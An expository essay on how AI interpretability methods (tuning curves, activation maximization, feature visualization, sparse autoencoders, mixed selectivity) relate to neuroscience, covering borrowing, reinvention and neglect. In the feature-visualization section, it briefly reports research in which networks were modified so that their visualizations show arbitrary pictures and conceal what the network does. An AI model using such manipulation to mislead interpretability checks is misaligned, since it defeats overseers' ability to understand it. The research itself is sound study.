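# What AI interpretability research borrowed, overlooked and reinvented from neuroscience

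## The two fields, their tools, and what counts as borrowing

Interpretability is research that explains why a trained neural network behaves as it does, mostly by examining its internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers design the procedure by which a network learns but do not choose what it learns. Neuroscientists have had a comparable problem with brains for more than a century, and many of their methods have close counterparts in interpretability. Researchers in both fields map what a neuron responds to, remove parts to see what fails, stimulate parts, and try to read information from the activity of many neurons at once. Some of these methods passed from neuroscience to interpretability. Others seem to have been developed independently in each field, and it takes some care to tell the two cases apart.

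Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the name and first used it publicly in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a network's decision and which many researchers had begun to distrust. Olah and his colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. People now use the name for almost any study of a model's internals, and also for a community of researchers.

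### Neurons, layers and activations

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of 2, so it outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so it outputs 0. This output is the neuron's activation, the counterpart of a biological neuron's firing rate. Without a nonlinear *f*, any stack of these neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

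A network has layers of neurons, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, had 8 layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, and later networks are far larger.

If a layer has *n* neurons, their activations for a given input are *n* numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. Distances and angles work in this space as they do on paper, even when *n* is several thousand. Each neuron is one axis, and other directions are mixtures of neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network's features, meaning the properties of the input that it represents, correspond to directions, which may or may not coincide with single neurons. A researcher who looks at one neuron therefore sees only one coordinate,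 while the feature of interest may involve several neurons.

Real neurons differ from this in most details. They signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which most artificial networks don't use. Artificial networks also learn through backpropagation, which *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) lists among the reasons to call them biologically implausible. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The same article reports that computational neuroscientists still expect to learn from the comparison. That seems reasonable, but the differences mean that a method that works on brains has to be validated again when someone applies it to a network.

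### Recording from brains and intervening in them

The classic recording tool is a single electrode, a fine wire that picks up the spikes of a cell next to its tip. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used one in 1959 to find cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges. An electrode gives precise timing, but only for the one cell the experimenter happened to reach. By the time Barrett and colleagues wrote, silicon probes and optical imaging could record hundreds of neurons at once. Newer equipment records thousands, which is still a tiny share of a mammal's brain.

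Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery by tracking blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of seconds. Its unit of measurement, the voxel, is usually a cube a few millimetres across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay for Harvard's Kempner Institute, that neuroscience still lacks a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour, despite a decade of major advances in neural recording.

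To find out what a brain region contributes, neuroscientists interfere with it. They study permanent lesions, silence tissue temporarily with drugs, or excite cells near an electrode with small currents. In optogenetics, they genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how such experiments showed that face-selective neurons play a part in perceiving faces. The experiments did not establish what those neurons compute.

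### Olah's 2021 note

In March 2021 Olah posted a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. He began by saying he didn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience". But he was struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he listed six advantages.

1. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, often millions, without noise or fatigue, and can come back to the same unchanged neurons later.
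2. They have the complete wiring diagram and the strength and sign of every connection. Neuroscientists labour to get the diagram alone.
3. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture. This weight-tying can cut the number of distinct neurons in early vision ten-thousandfold or more. Olah counted about 1,000 in InceptionV1, the image classifier his team studied, against some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.
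4. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust an image step by step until it drives a chosen neuron hard. Olah held that this technique, feature visualization, establishes causation.
5. They can switch neurons off, set them to any value or rewrite single weights. In one of his examples, researchers ablated neurons in an image generator and the trees and windows vanished from its pictures.
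6. Everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all knew unit 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist cannot hand a neuron to another laboratory.

He added that, as a bonus, no animal has to suffer for the work, and mentioned in passing that networks might one day deserve moral consideration too.

Barrett and colleagues had already listed the recordings, the known weights and the precise ablations in 2018. They also listed the full record of everything the network saw in training, and gradients, which show how the output would shift if any one weight changed slightly. But they were less optimistic, because researchers had all this access and still could not say how the networks worked. This suggested to them that better instruments would not be enough for neuroscience either. Olah returned to the theme in a 2026 keynote, given by video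 link to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he now asked neuroscientists for help and argued that if people cannot figure out language models, which are easier to study, they probably cannot figure out the brain.

Full access to a network removes the measurement noise, narrow electrode samples and guesswork about wiring that neuroscientists face. Weight-tying helps less than it did, because a patient team can read through a thousand neurons but nobody can do the same for a large language model. Researchers can also share a network only if its owner publishes the weights.

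Redundancy can hide what a component does even when researchers have full access to the system. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant motor area in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover before the delay ended. Apparently, either side could keep the plan and restore it to the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one might have concluded that it hardly mattered. Similarly, when researchers remove some of a language model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

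Recording every neuron in a network also doesn't solve the problem of distributed codes, because researchers must still find which directions in the neurons' combined activity mean something. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after they had excluded the individually selective neurons.

Another problem is that several explanations can fit the same data. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, do not yield a unique answer. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained autoencoders found different individual features but much the same broader subspaces. More experiments could in principle decide between rival explanations, but the number needed can be impractically large. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter,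 cites results showing that fully understanding a circuit can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A set of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ subsets that one might silence, which is about 10³⁰¹ for Olah's thousand early-vision neurons.

Neuroscientists have long faced these remaining problems, so their experience might be useful even to someone with perfect instruments.

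### Borrowing, reinvention and neglect

Borrowing means taking a method from neuroscience with a link that others can trace. Reinvention means arriving at substantially the same method, or the same warning about it, without such a link. Neglect means leaving unused a method or warning that neuroscientists had already published and that applied to artificial networks too. *Trading places* says that machine-learning researchers sometimes borrow neuroscience's tools outright and otherwise often "end up reinventing similar tools".

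Four kinds of evidence help decide whether interpretability researchers borrowed a method from neuroscience: how similar the procedures are, what the founding papers cite, what training their authors had, and what those authors said about their sources.

Two methods count as alike here only if their steps are alike. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, neuroscientists train a classifier on patterns of fMRI activity to identify, for instance, what kind of object a person was looking at. In linear probing, AI researchers train a classifier on a network's activations to identify some property of the input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two methods essentially equivalent, which is correct as far as procedure goes.

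Two fields can use the same tool without either having copied the other. Linear classifiers come from statistics, and either group could have picked them up there. Canonical correlation analysis is a clearer example. Given two sets of measurements, *X* and *Y*, it finds the weightings *u* and *v* for which *Xu* and *Yv* correlate most strongly. The statistician Harold Hotelling published it in 1936. Neuroscientists were using it to compare brain areas by 2014, and in 2017 machine-learning researchers extended it to compare the layers of a network. Both fields had a common source in Hotelling's work, so the dates alone don't establish that machine learning borrowed the method from neuroscience. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, goes back to 1901, and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied it to the internal states of a small language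 network in 1991. Sparse autoencoders have roots both in models of the visual cortex and in dictionary learning, a technique from signal processing and machine learning.

Similar methods may also give similar results in the two fields because convolutional networks, the standard design for images, were inspired by the visual system. Barrett and colleagues add that the study of brains and of artificial networks often went together at first and drifted apart later, and for some early ideas it may be pointless to ask which field they came from.

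Citations are better evidence of borrowing, but only if they appear in the paper that introduced the method. Later reviews are weaker evidence because their writers are judging other people's work, often years afterwards. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, for example, wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that early studies of single artificial neurons "paid homage" to neuroscience's neuron doctrine, the view that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Missing citations are little evidence against borrowing, because researchers can bring methods from one field to another without citing them. David Barrett had published on how neural circuits compensate for lost neurons, and Ari Morcos on population activity in the cortex, before they both worked on a 2018 study that deleted neurons from image classifiers.

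Olah's admission shows why authors' own statements need checking against the rest of the record. A year before he made it, *Zoom In* had called for an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology" and described three of its tests for curve-detecting neurons as classic methods of visual neuroscience. In its acknowledgements, the paper credits the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing the team in 2019 for not using tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. It also thanks Bruno Olshausen, who co-wrote a founding paper on sparse coding. Olah may well have known little neuroscience himself, but he was talking to experts in the field.

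A finding of borrowing needs likeness plus at least one of the other three. A finding of reinvention is always provisional, because it rests on not finding a link, and the link may run through a third party. Saphra and Wiegreffe charge mechanistic researchers with reinventing methods from an older community that studied language models, and a neuroscience method could have reached mechanistic researchers through that community. A method counts as neglected only if it would have been useful. Neuroscientists have built tools to cope with missing data, stitch separate recordings together and model the noise in spikes, and nobody should blame interpretability researchers for passing over solutions to problems they do not have.

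The number of years between a method's publication in neuroscience and its appearance in interpretability depends on what counts as an appearance. Neuroscientists introduced representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by which stimuli each treats as similar, in 2008. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites a 2020 paper for the method's use on artificial networks, which gives a lag of twelve years. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a 2014 comparison of this kind between a network and a monkey's visual cortex, which would reduce the lag to six. But the researchers who made that comparison wanted to explain the cortex, so the sensible rule is to count from the first clear description in neuroscience to the first use meant to explain a network. By that rule, the lag is at most twelve years, since an earlier paper may turn up. Warnings about a method should be counted separately,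 because researchers can adopt it long before they learn what went wrong with it in another field.

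## Receptive fields and preferred stimuli

One of the oldest ways to study a neuron is to present many stimuli and note which ones make it fire. The physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the term "receptive field" for the area of skin from which a stimulus could trigger a reflex. Keffer Hartline applied the term to vision in 1938, using it for the part of the retina that light must reach to make a particular nerve fibre fire. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts that Stephen Kuffler later found these retinal fields to be concentric, with "on" zones and "off" zones. A cell fires when light appears in an on zone or disappears from an off zone. Experimenters mapped a field by moving a small spot of light around the retina and recording the response at each position.

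When Hubel and Wiesel showed Kuffler's spots to cats, the cells in the visual cortex stayed silent. Then in 1958, after several hours on a single cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot. The find was lucky, because experimenters can only discover responses to stimuli they present.

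Hubel and Wiesel then described two kinds of cell. A simple cell has separate light and dark regions and roughly adds up the light falling on them, so an experimenter with a map of these regions can predict the cell's response to a new image. A complex cell also responds to edges or stripes at one orientation, but almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* calls this spatial phase invariance. Because of it, no fixed map of light and dark regions can describe a complex cell.

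### Tuning curves and random stimuli

To measure a tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and holds the rest constant. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) call this kind of measurement a classic approach in neuroscience and list more than a dozen interpretability papers that do something similar for neurons and other components. But the experimenter has to guess in advance which property matters. Testing every combination of values soon becomes impractical, because ten values for each of six properties make a million stimuli.

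Random stimuli remove some of the guesswork. The experimenter shows flickering noise, weights each noise image by the response it produced, and takes the average:

STA = (*r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)

Here *x* is a stimulus and *r* is the response to it. Neuroscientists call the result the spike-triggered average. It recovers the receptive field of a linear neuron if the noise has no preferred direction.

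Suppose every pixel is an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit that crudely models a simple cell outputs max(0, *w*·*x*), where *w*·*x* is the weighted sum of the pixels and the list of weights *w* has length 1. The unit responds to images that resemble *w*, and in directions perpendicular to *w* the positive and negative values cancel out. The average image, weighted by the unit's response, is √(π/2) *w*, or about 1.25*w*, which points in the same direction as *w*. With two pixels and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the average is roughly (0.75, 1.00).

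Now suppose the unit outputs (*w*·*x*)² instead. Like a complex cell, it responds equally to a pattern and to the same pattern with light and dark swapped. For every image *x* that excites it, −*x* is just as likely to appear and gets the same weight, so the average is zero. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the unit had no preference. Neuroscientists can detect the preference with spike-triggered covariance, which measures how widely the effective stimuli spread in each direction. Here the response-weighted variance is 3 along *w* and 1 in every direction at right angles to it, so *w* stands out.

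Interpretability researchers rarely need either technique in this form, because they can read a first-layer unit's weights directly and, for deeper units, compute how the output would change with each pixel. Leaving these techniques aside is therefore not neglect by the standard set out earlier. But the squared unit is still a problem for the methods they do use.

### Activation maximization

In Montréal, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the single input that drives a unit hardest:

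*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*

The function *h* is the unit's activation and *ρ* is a fixed length for the input. The method, called activation maximization, starts from random pixels, computes which small change would raise the activation most, makes that change, rescales the image to the fixed length and repeats until the activation stops rising. Without the fixed length there would often be no maximum, since the output of a unit like max(0, *w*·*x*) doubles whenever the contrast doubles.

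For that unit the answer is *ρw*, which has the same direction as the spike-triggered average. Half of all starting images give the unit an output and gradient of exactly zero, so the search can't progress from them. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximizing the sum before the nonlinearity. The squared unit has two equally good answers, *ρw* and −*ρw*, and each run of the search finds only the one on the same side as its starting point. Erhan and colleagues used nine random starts per unit, which for a squared unit would find both answers with a probability of 255/256. But they kept only the best-scoring image as the unit's filter, so two tied maxima would have looked like one.

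They tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Most of the random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. Some third-layer units produced shapes like digits, and others produced corners. They also tested each optimal pattern on the other units in the layer and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the search no longer converged on a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were simple.

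Erhan and colleagues described activation maximization as new, to the best of their knowledge. Physiologists had been doing something very similar since 1974, when Erich Harth and Evangelia Tzanakou introduced ALOPEX. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) describes how the procedure makes small random changes to a stimulus, correlates them with changes in the firing rate, and moves the stimulus in the direction that seems to increase firing. It was first used on neurons in the frog's visual system. Later groups studied shape-selective cells in monkeys with genetic algorithms, which breed new stimuli from the most effective old ones. Neuroscientists also had the fixed-length constraint, which they called fixed stimulus energy, and an efficient algorithm for finding the best stimulus for any quadratic neuron under that constraint.

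The Montréal report cites none of this work among its 18 references. Its only neuroscience reference is Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper on sparse coding, cited as the source of the image patches. The authors knew that physiologists study single neurons, since they compare their approach to that work and mention complex cells. But nothing suggests they knew physiologists had been optimizing stimuli by computer for 35 years.

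DiMattina and Zhang's review also contains a mathematical result that bears on everything built on the Montréal method. If each neuron's output in a layered network always rises with its input, no layer has more neurons than the one before, and the weights are not degenerate, then every neuron's best stimulus must lie on the boundary of the space of allowed stimuli. The limit a researcher sets on the stimuli therefore helps determine what the "preferred" stimulus looks like. Many image networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but their users ran into the same difficulty in practice.

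### Feature visualization and causes

When researchers applied activation maximization to large image classifiers, they mostly got noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output but looks like nothing recognizable. To get recognizable pictures, some researchers maximize *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the activation and *R*(*x*) is a penalty, for example on differences between neighbouring pixels. Others blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only robust patterns remain. A stronger method searches only among pictures that a separate image-generating network can produce, which gives natural colours and whole objects instead of scattered fragments.

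Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) arranged these options on a spectrum in *Feature Visualization*. At one end is unconstrained search, which produces meaningless noise. At the other, the researcher picks the images in a dataset that activate the unit most. These images are realistic, but they can mislead. A unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch might be detecting the bird or the branch, and optimization is supposed to show which.

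Olah put the case most strongly in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, where he argued that anything in a feature visualization is there because it made the neuron fire more. If the neuron were detecting a watermark, the watermark would appear in the visualization. He added a caveat about regularization, the general name for penalties like *R*.

The argument nearly holds for an unregularized search on a simple unit, because each step adds only what raises the activation. But plain gradient ascent on max(0, *w*·*x*) never removes the part of the starting noise perpendicular to *w*, which only becomes relatively smaller as the rest grows. The caveat about regularization also matters a lot, because nobody uses an unregularized search on a large network. When the search uses a generating network, as the 2017 article acknowledges, it may be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the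 generator.

The same article contains two further problems for the argument. One optimized image for a unit in InceptionV1 showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the researchers added a term that rewarded several images for differing from each other, some of the new images had no eyes, and the unit responded mainly to fur texture. It also fired for a spoon of about the right colour and texture. The eyes may well have raised the activation in the first image, but the unit didn't need them. The researchers also warn that the diversity term can itself add unrelated things, such as eyes, to an image.

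Nguyen and colleagues point out that a visualization may also fail to show what distinguishes a unit from others. An image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output too, sometimes more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. I therefore take a feature visualization as good evidence that a pattern can drive a unit, but as much weaker evidence about what usually drives it.

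### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study of a single type of artificial neuron, used feature visualization as only one of several tests. It examined ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves, each at its own orientation, and concentrated on one, 3b:379. Many of the images that excited this neuron most were clocks, so someone who looked only at those images might have called it a clock detector.

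Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. He looked at so many that he began to see afterimages and could no longer be sure of the faint curves. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. Curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the neuron's expected activation, a measure that gives more weight to strong responses. But most of the images he labelled as curves seemed to produce little or no response. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

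They then measured tuning curves by rotating images, and found that each neuron's response fell smoothly on either side of its preferred angle. They also drew artificial curves with different angles and radii, some of which drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Colour and filling made little difference. But some barely visible changes in angle or radius moved the response by several standard deviations, which was unexpected given the smooth tuning curves.

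Cammarata and colleagues wrote that earlier experiments on curve-detecting neurons in brains had "specifically inspired" their artificial stimuli. According to their list of contributions, Olah was already making prototype tuning curves in mid-2018, so Wandell's prompting in 2019 probably encouraged work that had already begun. The team later reused the stimuli in *Curve Circuits* (2021) to check that curve neurons they had built by hand responded like the learned ones.

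Vision scientists also applied their methods to artificial networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports showing AlexNet the 362 shapes that physiologists had used on monkeys in 2001. Tuning can also involve more complex properties than shape. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes earlier work that found paths through one InceptionV1 layer corresponding to the number of fruit in a picture, the number of people, and how blurred the foliage was.

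A well-tuned neuron may matter little to a network's performance. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites several studies in which the tuning of single units had far less to do with performance than neuroscientists would have assumed. She suspects that neuroscientists came to emphasize tuning partly because for decades they could record only one neuron at a time.

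### Natural or artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists had argued about which stimuli to use well before this. In 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* printed two opposing essays. Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan favoured natural scenes, arguing that the visual system evolved to process them and may respond to them in ways that simple stimuli don't reveal. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon replied with *In Praise of Artifice*. They agreed that a good model must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but thought such scenes were poor stimuli for experiments, because so many of their properties vary together that it is hard to tell which one drives a neuron.

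In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images or natural photographs better help people predict what activates a unit in an artificial network. They showed people images of one kind that strongly activated a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

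This doesn't refute Rust and Movshon, because the test images were photographs, and people who had studied photographs could succeed by matching things that merely tend to occur together. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, guessing that it responds to birds gives the right prediction for most photographs but the wrong account of the unit. But predicting behaviour on ordinary images is one of the main things people want from a visualization, and the synthetic pictures did it less well than a baseline that takes almost no work to produce.

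Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They added small circuits to a network so that its feature visualizations showed arbitrary pictures while it still processed natural images normally. Someone who wanted to hide what a network does could presumably do the same. They also found that unmodified networks process feature visualizations differently from natural images. A pattern can therefore cause a unit to fire, as Olah argued, but through a pathway that natural images hardly use.

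Natural examples have a comparable weakness. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one dataset but could share a different theme in another. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so the theme partly reflects which sentences were available. Some of these neurons may have several meanings, but a researcher with only one dataset couldn't tell.

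The remedy in both fields is to use several kinds of stimuli and check whether the results agree, as Cammarata and colleagues did in their curve study. This is slow, and they spent months on the curve neurons when they had expected to spend a week.

### Descriptions written by language models

No team can give that much attention to every neuron in a language model, so researchers have used other models to do the work. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and asked it for a short description of the neuron. They then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone, and scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions,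 well under 1%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

The scoring step resembles an encoding model in neuroscience, which predicts neural responses from properties of the stimulus. He and colleagues thought such models were comparatively rare in interpretability and worth adopting because, unlike top-activating examples, they show how much of a neuron's activity a description leaves unexplained.

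By 2025 researchers were applying automatic description mainly to the learned directions, or features, that sparse autoencoders produce, and had begun to question whether inputs alone were enough to describe them. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on the text that activated a feature often failed to capture its effect on the model's output. Descriptions based on the words the feature made more likely captured that effect better, and combining both worked best overall. Receptive fields in the brain have the same limitation, since they describe what reaches a neuron but not what its signals do afterwards.

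### Optimized images for real neurons

In 2019 three groups used methods from artificial networks to find preferred stimuli for living neurons. One of them, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), traces the search for such stimuli back to Hartline and to Edgar Adrian and Detlev Bronk. This group recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice viewing natural images, trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, and ran activation maximization on the network. They then showed the mice the resulting images while recording from the same neurons. The images drove the neurons more strongly than the striped patches that would be the textbook choice, and many contained more complicated shapes.

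Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did something similar in area V4 of the monkey's visual cortex. Their images pushed neurons beyond the activity that natural photographs produced, and could to some extent activate one recording site while keeping activity at neighbouring sites low. Carlos Ponce and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find effective images without modelling the neurons. The algorithm adjusted the inputs to an image-generating network according to how strongly a monkey's neurons fired at each picture. This combined the physiologists' older search method with a tool from machine learning.

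In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah doubted that images made using a model of a real neuron could establish causes as firmly as feature visualization does. He argued that part of an image might be there only because it excites the model, and the real neuron might not need it. Showing the image to the animal can confirm that the whole image excites the neuron, but not that every part is needed. Experimenters have to remove parts and test again to find that out. The dog-fur unit suggests that the same precaution is wise for artificial neurons.

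InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to short lines sticking out at right angles from a curve, and nobody is sure why. Cammarata and colleagues note a parallel in a monkey's V4, where one of the synthesized images that most strongly activated a neuron was a round shape with lines protruding from it. They call this weak evidence, which seems right, since it comes from a single neuron.

### What came from neuroscience, and how late

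The tuning curves and artificial shapes count as fully borrowed because the procedures match and the researchers named their source. Hubel and Wiesel reported orientation-selective cells in 1959, and *Curve Detectors* appeared in 2020, a lag of at most 61 years. Most of that time passed before there were networks worth studying in this way.

Activation maximization looks like a reinvention. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues retrospectively described it as a neuroscience method, but the 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues does not cite a neuroscience source for it. That report came 35 years after ALOPEX. Here too the number exaggerates the delay, because Erhan and colleagues date the first efficient training of deep networks to 2006, so interpretability researchers had the method within three years of having deep networks to use it on.

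Interpretability researchers noticed some of these problems sooner than others. Erhan and colleagues observed in 2009 that it can be hard to tell which part of a natural image excites a unit. Rust and Movshon had made a similar complaint four years earlier. It took until 2021 for Borowski's and Bolukbasi's groups to test how far people could rely on synthetic images and on examples from a single dataset, after feature visualization had been in wide use for years. In a 2013 review that would have been useful to people working on feature visualization, DiMattina and Zhang had cautioned that an optimal stimulus reveals little about a neuron unless the experimenter also studies the neuron's responses to other stimuli.

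## Selective neurons, mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

Mapping what single neurons respond to makes most sense if single neurons matter a great deal, as the physiologist Horace Barlow thought. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he proposed what he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology, in which people perceive something when a small number of highly selective neurons fire and the great majority stay silent. He suggested that each active neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

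Jerome Lettvin had already made up a more extreme idea as a joke for his students at MIT around 1969. His "grandmother cell" is a single neuron that fires only when you see or think of your grandmother. Barlow's doctrine didn't require grandmother cells in this strict sense, because he expected several selective neurons to be active for any one scene.

### Neurons for people, sentiment and Spider-Man

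In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobe to find the source of their seizures. Some neurons fired for one particular person, almost regardless of how that person was shown. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* describes a neuron in the hippocampus that responded to photographs of Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors.

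He et al. count this cell as a real example of a grandmother neuron. Quiroga and his co-authors rejected that interpretation in a 2008 article, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-Cell' Coding in the Medial Temporal Lobe*. Electrodes reach only a few dozen neurons in a patient, who sees perhaps a hundred pictures. If only one neuron in the whole region fired for Halle Berry, researchers would almost never find it. Many neurons therefore probably respond to her, and each of them probably also responds to things the patient wasn't shown. One neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston, for instance, also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Quiroga later called such neurons "concept cells".

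Single neurons with a clear meaning also attracted attention in AI. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. This "sentiment neuron" influenced many later studies, but in 2019 two researchers removed it and found that the network could still label sentiment about as well without it.

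The closest counterparts to Quiroga's cells were in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match pictures with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, this neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing. Other neurons responded to emotions, animals and famous people, as neurons in the medial temporal lobe do.

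The article cites four of Quiroga's papers, including the one from 2008, and its list of contributions credits Nick Cammarata with drawing the connection to the brain. The team used this comparison to frame the article, but found the neurons with the usual interpretability tools, feature visualization and top-activating images.

The artificial neurons were also no more selective than the biological ones. A Donald Trump neuron fired weakly for Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues found no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but they did find a *Friends* neuron that fired for her. They also searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none, although CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from the city and sometimes from which neighbourhood. OpenAI suggested that the network holds this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form, which a search of single neurons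 would miss.

### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists who recorded from the prefrontal cortex during complicated tasks often found neurons that were hard to label. A neuron might respond to a particular picture only if it came second and the monkey would later have to recognize it. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* that such responses are useful. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of task variables, and the way it combines them is crucial.

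Suppose an animal must respond when exactly one of two cues appears. Let *a* be 1 if the first cue appears and 0 otherwise, and let *b* do the same for the second. The correct answer is called the exclusive or, XOR. One neuron signals *a*, another signals *b*, and a linear readout computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*

For any choice of weights, *s*(0,0) + *s*(1,1) equals *s*(1,0) + *s*(0,1), because both equal *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. But XOR requires *s*(0,0) and *s*(1,1) to be below the threshold and the other two scores to be above it, which would make the first sum smaller than the second. So no linear readout of these neurons can compute XOR. Adding neurons that respond to 2*a* + *b* or some other weighted sum doesn't help, because any weighted sum of their responses still has the same form.

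Now add a neuron that fires only when both cues appear, so that its output is the product *ab*. The readout can then compute

*a* + *b* − 2*ab*

which is 0 with no cue, 1 with either cue alone, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both. An ordinary artificial neuron can supply the product, because ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) equals *ab* when the inputs are 0 or 1. There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two cues. A linear readout of *a* and *b* can implement 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite, and with *ab* it can implement all 16.

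The reason is that the four situations are the corners of a square in the plane of *a* and *b*, and the product neuron lifts one corner out of that plane. A flat boundary can then separate any set of corners from the rest. Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and Rigotti generalized the point in *Why Neurons Mix* (2016): nonlinear mixing raises the dimension of a population's activity, so downstream neurons can learn many different rules from it with simple linear readouts.

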